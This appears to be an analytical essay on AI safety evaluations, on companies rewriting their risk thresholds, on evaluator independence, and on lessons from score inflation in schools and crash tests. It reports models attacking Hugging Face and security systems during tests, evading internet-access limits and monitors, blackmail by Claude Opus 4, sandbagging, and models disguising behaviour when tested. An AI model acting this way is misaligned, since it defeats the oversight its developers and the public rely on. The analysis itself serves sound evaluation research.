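Both companies acted while they were still unsure, as a safety threshold should make them do. Neither result kept the model off the market for long. A company can also slow down without a bad result, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model in November 2026. Amodei (2026) presents that delay as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

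### When aiming at a test does no harm

Aiming at a test is harmless if its items sample the whole risk, because engineers then have no easier way to raise the score than to make the model safer in general. If the items leave out part of the risk, the score can become nearly perfect while that part stays the same, like the untested 30% in the example above.

Company frameworks almost inevitably omit some dangers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk had to meet five criteria in 2025 before OpenAI would track it, and one was being measurable. OpenAI put less well understood dangers, such as a model deliberately underperforming on tests, in a separate research category. This is sensible if the aim is thresholds that people can apply, but a dangerous ability may fall outside them because nobody knows how to test for it.

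A company can also miss gaps within a category it tracks. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and revised its past risk rating for that category. Any checks the company ran during those months missed the gap.

Fixes also have to address the causes of failures, not just the items that failed. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can generate artificial variants and train a new classifier on them. This covers more than the original prompt, but a different trick that exploits the same weakness may still work. Anthropic's researchers told nostalgebraist that they had this worry about blackmail in Claude Opus 4 and chose not to train on similar scenarios. If a company patches the failed items without fixing the cause, a pass shows only that the patches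 work.

Testing the same tendency in another form can show whether training changed the tendency itself or only the result on one test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action during office work, and Astra never tried to get around the block. Agreement between two such different tests suggests that OpenAI had changed a general tendency. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had stated in the same post that neither test guided training.

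Finally, evaluators have to replace used test items with new ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks for publicly known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws.

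A model that remembers the answers to a test of dangerous ability looks more dangerous than it is, so the error leads to caution. But on a refusal test, having practised the items makes a model look safer than it is. Developers therefore most need new items after a good result, when they have the least reason to look for them.

This last condition conflicts with the launch-day argument for fixing a number in advance. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations specified beforehand. Anthropic dropped them partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. A company could perhaps fix the pass mark and the method of choosing test items, but not the items themselves. Someone would still have to check that new items were as hard as the old ones.

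### Companies can rewrite their own thresholds

The main objection to relying on thresholds is that the companies bound by them also write them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed theirs repeatedly, usually giving reasons.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own prompts more testing, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | The levels first considered would not need those safeguards |
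| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full testing at least every six months, not every three | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion leaves the framework | It did not fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
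| February 2026 | Anthropic | No unconditional promise to hold models back until safeguards are adequate | If one company paused alone, the least careful could set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The research-automation threshold requires progress to speed up overall, not merely to be faster than it would be without AI | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

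Some of these reasons are persuasive. Anthropic had finished one round of testing three days late because its teams wanted to get better performance out of the model, and a rule that penalises more careful testing should change. Anthropic also tightened the rules in some revisions, adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for weapons development by state programmes in 2025.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. It took effect the same month Claude Opus 4 became the first model under the ASL-3 standard. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic may have been right that the wider exclusion made little difference to the risk, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have made the change if the original standard had been easy to meet.

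OpenAI's revision also drew criticism from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He regretted the loss of the two lowest of the original four risk levels, which had helped people compare models that were not yet dangerous. He also rejected the argument for removing persuasion from the framework. The original Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

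Competition gives companies a standing reason to lower their safety requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rests on similar reasoning. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

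Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, so it is the best test of whether having one helps. One way to cross the threshold is for AI abilities to improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, progress at twice the speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and narrowed it in July.

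Estimating the acceleration did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The outside evaluator METR, which had seen the private version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

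On November 10, in documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, so the July rewording had not let it avoid the threshold for long. The number also gave METR something definite to check, unlike a bare judgement of "low risk". But Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess the decision, and that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can propose another change to the threshold, and the board can approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, without any outside body having to agree.

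## The view that the fault lies in whom evaluators answer to

A company that can rewrite its own thresholds usually also employs the people who test its models against them, or decides which outsiders may do so. Some critics think this control over evaluators matters more than the choice of thresholds or tests, because a target does damage mainly when evaluators depend on someone who wants the model to pass. An evaluator with nothing to lose can replace a test that engineers have trained against, insist on publishing four failed attempts along with the one success, or write that a high score means little, but one whose career or contract is at stake has reasons not to.

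An evaluator's lack of independence can make a pass weaker evidence of safety, even when nobody has trained the model on the test. In the earlier example, safe models passed 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. Suppose an evaluator under pressure excuses one failure in four, perhaps because the prompt was unrealistic or the harmful answer was too vague to use. Each excuse might be defensible, and some would be correct. But unsafe models now pass 40% of the time and safe ones about 96%, so the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 4.75 to 2.4. A pass then raises confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 71%, instead of to 83%.

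However, even an honest, independent evaluator will report a pass that means almost nothing if engineers have trained the model to pass the test. People who blame evaluators' lack of independence must therefore also believe that independent evaluators would notice the problem and have the access and money to build a better test.

Evaluators can depend on a developer through a reporting line, payment or access. An employee needs the goodwill of managers who decide on promotions and budgets, and so may see everything but be afraid to report it. Those managers may also not pass a finding upwards. A contractor needs the developer's fee, and even a charity that takes no money from developers can lose its access to unreleased models.

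### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI changed its reporting lines in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

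Since the merger, the executive above Heidecke who receives a safety team's objections is also responsible for the research those objections might delay. Building and measuring already overlapped before the merger, because Heidecke's job included both making models behave well and testing them for dangerous abilities.

A second report, in August, drew more attention. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI then told the same outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI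 self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The factual dispute is narrower than the headlines suggested. Nobody denies that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says this arrangement is the Preparedness team, while the objection in the original article was that no single team now had the whole picture. That could matter if a model's abilities are tolerable individually but dangerous in combination, though Jain can presumably put the findings together.

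Neither account mentions a pass-rate target, and a reporting line by itself shows only that pressure is possible. The evaluators' later work is better evidence, and it doesn't simply show them giving management the results it wanted. Days after the reported break-up, OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that around the start of October the company cancelled the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Evaluators who worked under a research executive had therefore produced a result that stopped a product. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and the same structure might work less well under less scrutiny.

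### The case for keeping evaluators close

One good reason to have evaluators work alongside the people who train models is that they can report faults early, when there is less pressure to keep quiet. Fixing a fault found in the middle of training may take a few weeks, whereas finding the same fault the day before a launch means calling off the launch.

Early testing also matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims would already do damage in training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* cites him among evaluators who want outside testing to start during training.

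Insiders can also do better evaluations. An outsider who cannot see the training data has no good way to check whether it included the test items. Insiders can compare snapshots of the model, read its internal reasoning and run as many attempts as their computing budget allows. Their advantage matters most on dangerous-capability tests, because the people who know best how to get the most out of a model are often the ones who trained it.

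However, a researcher who has spent months improving a model may be slow to believe that it is dangerous, and evaluations that guide training lose some of their value as evidence. Companies can limit both problems by having evaluators work beside the training team every day but report to the board, or to an employer outside the company. The advantages of working inside the company don't depend on reporting to someone in charge of research.

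### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson thinks the problem is more fundamental than rules or organisational structure. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and he explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to a Chinese account, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company, where he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

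Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take the care he believes is needed. He blamed iterative deployment, a method the company is proud of, in which it releases a product, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it. In his view this guarantees regular failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. After the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI tightened its security, yet a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although its designers had intended it to.

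David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. He also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, partly because current models may recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

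In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, according to Constantin's summary. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. This reply addresses some of the specific failures but doesn't really address the charge about pace, though the cancelled launch that same week suggests OpenAI was willing to slow down at least once.

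Robinson's testimony supports the idea that launch dates act as an informal throughput target. It gives less support to the view that reporting lines are mostly to blame, because a culture of hurry would affect evaluators whoever they reported to. The incidents that press accounts cite from the essay are failures of containment and monitoring, and do not show an evaluator skewing a result to please a superior.

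爱范儿 reports that some commenters questioned his motives and wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how much they had cashed in. A defender answered that people without money cannot afford to tell the truth, and that having money does not make what someone says false. If the defender is right, employees who still depend on the company for income are underrepresented among its public critics, and outsiders will tend to hear about problems late.

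### Outside testers need permission

Outside evaluators don't report to a manager at the company, but they depend on the company for access to its models. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributes the short testing periods that outsiders complain about, and the limits on what they can use, to this dependence. Testers often have to share one connection to the model, which caps how many requests they can send, so they may hit the cap before they have run a thorough test.

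Letting developers choose their testers can matter even if no tester softens a finding. If honest groups differ in how strict they are, developers may invite the stricter ones back less often, and over time the published results will come from the more lenient ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Some evaluators have been willing to annoy the companies they work with, as Apollo Research did over the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and METR did over Anthropic's research threshold. Both continued to get work inside leading companies. But they are among the best-known evaluators, and a company that dropped either would attract attention, which gives them more protection than a small firm looking for its second contract.

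Outsiders also rely on employees who will talk to them, and this became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026 after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

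OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that everything depends on what kind of information they had mishandled. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell a reasonable dismissal from a reprisal. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals was already discouraging open disagreement, which could be true even if the company had good grounds for firing them.

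Embedding outside evaluators in a company is meant to let them see what employees see without answering to its management. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

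NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers were disappointed with the pilot, which they thought fell far short of the promised access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge but welcomed it because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found that plausible.

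By December 4, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against their users, or whether the safeguards would catch it if they did. This is Apollo's side, and there may be sound security reasons for the limits. Still, it supports Chan's point fairly directly, because OpenAI could change the terms after the two had agreed on the work. Apollo's public complaint also counts against the idea that testers always keep quiet to stay welcome.

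Control over publication is a subtler problem. In September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix any problems they find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale, the delay could last until customers are already using it.

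### A proposal for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would replace these negotiated favours with something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the company as a whole as well as its products, including how it uses models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how it makes decisions about safety. Such an audit would cover a reorganisation like OpenAI's.

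Auditors' access would depend on how much assurance the audit is meant to provide. It could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards and some regulators could receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter one.

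The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditors had to rely on the company's word. A careless company could therefore in principle receive a high-level audit with a highly critical conclusion.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended for all frontier developers |
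| 2 | More private information, less reliance on company statements, risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Conclusions would also come with conditions and expire when those conditions no longer held, for instance after a major update to a model. This would address the problem of companies citing an audit long after the system has changed.

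Payment is the least settled part of what Brundage and colleagues propose. They recognise the risk in having the audited company pay and call for urgent work on alternatives, but do not choose one. In the meantime they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could catch auditors who had grown too lenient, but taking the payment decision away from the company would remove part of the temptation to be lenient. Researchers have tested that change in payment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

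### Independent evaluators have interests too

An evaluator independent of the developer still needs attention, money and work. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that these needs push evaluators towards dramatic findings. A report that a model *can* scheme against its users makes a good headline, nearly as good if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore gain little from measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, although this information may be more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model.

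Developers can also gain from alarming results. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking can be good publicity, because it shows how capable the model is. Leicht suspects that companies encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. If so, testers might keep a company's favor by reporting dramatic dangers, while appearing unafraid to criticize it.

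Evaluators who want headlines make failures less informative, whereas critics of in-house evaluation worry about evaluators who make passes less informative to please a developer. In the earlier example, a failure is 16 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one (80% against 5%). If an evaluator who wants attention presents one pass in ten as a failure, unsafe models fail 82% of the time and safe ones 14.5%, and the ratio drops below 6. A pass from this evaluator is still as informative as before, because an evaluator keen to find fault has little reason to pass a model that failed.

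Leicht also objects that many evaluation groups share funders with policy organisations that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect asking the state to guarantee work for their sister organisations. He mentions Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already cost the bill some political support. A similar objection could be made to the audit proposal, whose many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI later chose for its pilot. This overlap is a reason to have someone else set the requirement, but not to think the proposal wrong, since people who do a job tend to know how it should be done.

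Leicht offers arguments and examples rather than a count of exaggerated findings, and part of the essay is out of date. Leicht complained that alarming results had no effect on whether companies released a model, which was fair when OpenAI's o1 was new. Since then, results have changed the terms of Astra's release and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Leicht's worry about crying wolf still applies, because each alarming report that leads to nothing makes the next one easier to ignore.

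The essay's remedy is to divide the roles. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with no cause to promote, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Someone would also have to turn the results into a plain recommendation, anywhere from "do not release" to "release without limits". An evaluator who recommended against a release that then went well would have to explain the recommendation, unless the developer had added safeguards in response to the warning.

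## Do gains on a targeted test carry over to what it stands for?

An evaluator who recommends release because of a high score assumes that whatever raised the score also made the model safer. Supporters of targets think this is usually true to some degree, while those who think a test stops being evidence once passing is required expect little of the gain to reflect greater safety. Schools and car makers have worked towards published tests for decades, so researchers have been able to check whether gains on those tests carry over.

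The good studies share a method. The researchers find a second measure of the same thing, one that nobody gains by raising, and see how far each measure moved once the first became a target. Dividing one change by the other gives a rough rate:

carry-over = gain on the unrewarded measure ÷ gain on the targeted test

In the earlier example of a test suite that covered 70% of harmful requests, the model's compliance fell by 9 percentage points on the suite but by only 6.3 points overall. This means 70% of the gain carried over (6.3 ÷ 9), a figure that can't be calculated from the suite's results alone.

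Education researchers usually give gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread, to compare tests with different scales. For a sense of size, cutting classes from 22 young children to 15 raised their scores by about 0.2 standard deviations in a well-known Tennessee experiment.

### Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that its pupils had taken for years. Children in the third, sixth and eighth grades who scored too low had to attend summer school and repeat the year if they failed again. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

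Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed pupils in those three grades from 1993 to 2000. He compared their scores with what earlier trends predicted and with scores in other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. By 2000, Chicago's pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.2 above it in reading.

The same children also took a state exam that played no part in the new policy. Chicago's scores on it had been catching up with those of other Illinois cities before 1997, and they did not catch up any faster afterwards. Once Jacob allowed for the earlier trend, the policy seemed to have slightly lowered state exam scores, so the gains on the targeted test carried over little, if at all. In the published version, *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005), he limits this finding to younger pupils.

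Answers to individual questions help to explain the difference. Jacob compared years in which Chicago used an identical version of the Iowa maths test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on arithmetic and basic number concepts, which the test emphasises, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and word problems. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 on the first fifth. They had apparently become more willing to keep trying until the end, which raises scores without improving reading ability.

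Jacob is more cautious about the comparison in *High Stakes in Chicago*, an Education Next article for general readers. The state exam put more weight on problem-solving, so even honest teaching for the Iowa test might have raised state scores only slightly. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state exam once the Iowa test decided whether they moved up a grade. Before 1996 the state exam had arguably mattered more, because newspapers printed the results. The comparison also covers only the policy's first two years, since Illinois replaced its exam in 1999.

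He also objects to treating a narrow gain as worthless. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something, even if scores on a broader exam barely move. Chicago's state scores kept rising in absolute terms, so the extra arithmetic may not have set pupils back much elsewhere. A developer could fairly claim the same kind of narrow gain for a model that has learned to refuse one kind of dangerous request, as long as the developer didn't present it as a general improvement.

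### Texas

Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) checked these gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam taken by a sample of pupils in each participating state.

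NAEP is about as good a second measure as schools have. Outsiders choose which schools take part, and trained administrators run the exam instead of the children's own teachers. Each child answers only some of the questions, so the exam can cover far more material than one child could get through. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a head teacher has little to gain by preparing pupils for it.

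Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Even these smaller gains overstate Texas's progress, because reading scores rose across the country. White pupils in Texas exceeded the national trend by only 0.08, and pupils of colour did not exceed it.

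In fourth-grade maths, by contrast, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the rest of the country. The state test overstated this improvement too, but most of the children had become substantially better at maths.

The state test was most misleading about inequality. The gap between white and black pupils' scores shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. One possible reason is that the state test was too easy for some pupils, who could not score any higher while others caught up. Safety tests on which every new model gets top marks hide differences between models in the same way.

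Klein and colleagues think drilling is a plausible explanation for most of the discrepancy, though they did not observe it directly. Texas published its questions after each exam and wrote new ones every year, but the new ones closely resembled the old in wording, graphics and topics. The new questions therefore did little to prevent drilling, because teachers could prepare students for the next exam by having them practise on the previous one.

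These conclusions were controversial. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and his colleagues worked, had praised Texas for its NAEP results the same year, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presented the two papers as conflicting. They conflict less than the title suggests, since the other team compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds and did not examine whether the state test exaggerated gains. Toenjes (2005) also challenged Klein's paper in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?* But the problem was not limited to Texas, as Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* later found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

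### Teachers who altered answers

Some of the gains in Chicago were fraudulent. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used eight years of question-by-question results from the city's schools to look for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets also had unusual patterns of answers. In one class, more than half the children gave the same answers to nine consecutive hard questions near the end of the test.

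They estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Cheating also responded to incentives. In classes with weak past results, the rate of cheating on any one subject test rose by roughly half a percentage point under each of the new policies, from a base of 1.1%. Classes with strong past results, which had little to fear, showed no significant change.

However, cheating explains almost none of Chicago's improvement. Jacob and Levitt calculate that the extra cheating would have raised the city's average reading score by only about a hundredth of a school year, even if each case of cheating had raised a class's results by two years. Honest teachers responding to the test in ordinary ways raised the average far more.

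In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt try out their method (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Specially trained staff retested 117 classes a few weeks after the main exam and guarded the answer sheets closely. In reading, the most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points, more than a typical pupil gains in a year. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns did slightly better than before, and randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points.

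The retest worked well against fraud, but it used another version of the same exam, so a class that had spent the year practising Iowa-style questions would have kept its gains just as a class with an inspiring teacher would. Similarly, an outsider who reruns a developer's own test suite can confirm that the developer reported its scores honestly, but a model trained narrowly for the suite will pass again.

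### No Child Left Behind

The best evidence that targets can produce real gains comes from the No Child Left Behind Act. This US law, signed in 2002, made every state test pupils each year from the third to the eighth grade and penalise schools that persistently fell short. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) measured the law's effect using only scores from NAEP, a separate test that teachers had little reason to teach to.

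Because the law applied everywhere, Dee and Jacob needed a comparison group. They used states that had introduced similar policies in the 1990s, where the law changed less. They measured how far these states and the others each departed from their earlier trends after 2002, and treated the difference between the two groups as the effect of the law. A recession or a new maths curriculum that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

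By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, about as much as the smaller classes in Tennessee did. Eighth-graders improved less in maths, and the gains were mainly among those who had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no consistent improvement in fourth-grade reading.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a measure becomes useless once it is a target. The state tests were targets, and children's maths scores rose on NAEP, which carried no reward. But Dee and Jacob did not compare the NAEP gains with gains on the state tests, so their study does not show how much of the state-test gains carried over. The state scores may well have risen much more.

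In Texas too, gains carried over better in maths than in reading. Jacob suggests that reading depends more on families and life outside school, whereas maths depends mostly on teaching. Another possible reason is that teachers can raise arithmetic scores by teaching arithmetic, which is useful on any maths exam. Reading scores may be easier to raise by practising the format of the test than by making children better readers.

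### The other side of the car

Crash tests are more clearly connected to safety than school exams are, but car makers also concentrated on what the tests measured. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, introduced its small-overlap test. A car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer quarter of its front, as if it had clipped a tree or a pole. Such crashes are hard to survive because the impact misses the main structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes.

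IIHS ran the test on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating, "good", after the changes.

IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. In the results below, "intrusion" means how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

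| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical; the rating fell because of the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door-hinge pillar tore off |
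| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be chance, but four of the seven models had a clearly weaker passenger side. Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thinks the makers of the other two weaker models probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that wouldn't be visible.

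IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that would get improvements into more cars quickly, so they weren't cheating, and the changes did protect drivers. But a buyer who saw a "good" rating would naturally have assumed it covered the front passenger too.

IIHS also ran an older test, which hits 40% of the car's front, on the passenger side of two of the models. Both did well, including the RAV4, which had done worst in the newer small-overlap test. This is probably because carmakers sell the same designs in countries where people drive on the left, and testers there hit the other side. An IIHS engineer said of the small-overlap test, "we're the only organization conducting the test". Toyota had therefore protected both sides of the RAV4 against the older type of crash, but only the left side against the small-overlap crash, which had always been tested on that side.

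IIHS could have avoided the problem by choosing at random which side to test. It already did this in its roof-strength test, as Kelsey Mays reported for Cars.com, so carmakers had to reinforce both sides of the roof. Choosing at random costs no more, since each car still needs only one test.

IIHS eventually added a separate passenger-side test, and from the 2018 model year a car needed a good or acceptable result in it to win the top award (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). None of the midsize cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs were rated good, compared with one of seven in 2016 (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). The rounds tested different sets of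 cars, so they are not strictly comparable, but the results suggest that makers could fix the weakness fairly quickly once someone measured it.

Deaths on the road would be a better second measure than another crash test. IIHS counted more than 1,600 front-seat passengers killed in frontal crashes in 2014, but that figure covers every kind of frontal crash and does not show how many of those passengers a stronger passenger side would have saved. Mays explains that passenger death rates are also hard to calculate because many cars that crash carry only a driver. The crash tests therefore show that passengers were less protected than drivers, but not how many people died as a result.

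### Why some gains carry over

A gain seems to carry over when the easiest way to raise the score also produces the real benefit. The small-overlap crash test meets this condition because the usual way to stop a barrier from crushing the driver's legs is to strengthen the car around them. The improvement was limited to the driver's side because the test covered only that side. In Chicago, teachers could raise scores most easily through arithmetic, so pupils improved most at arithmetic.

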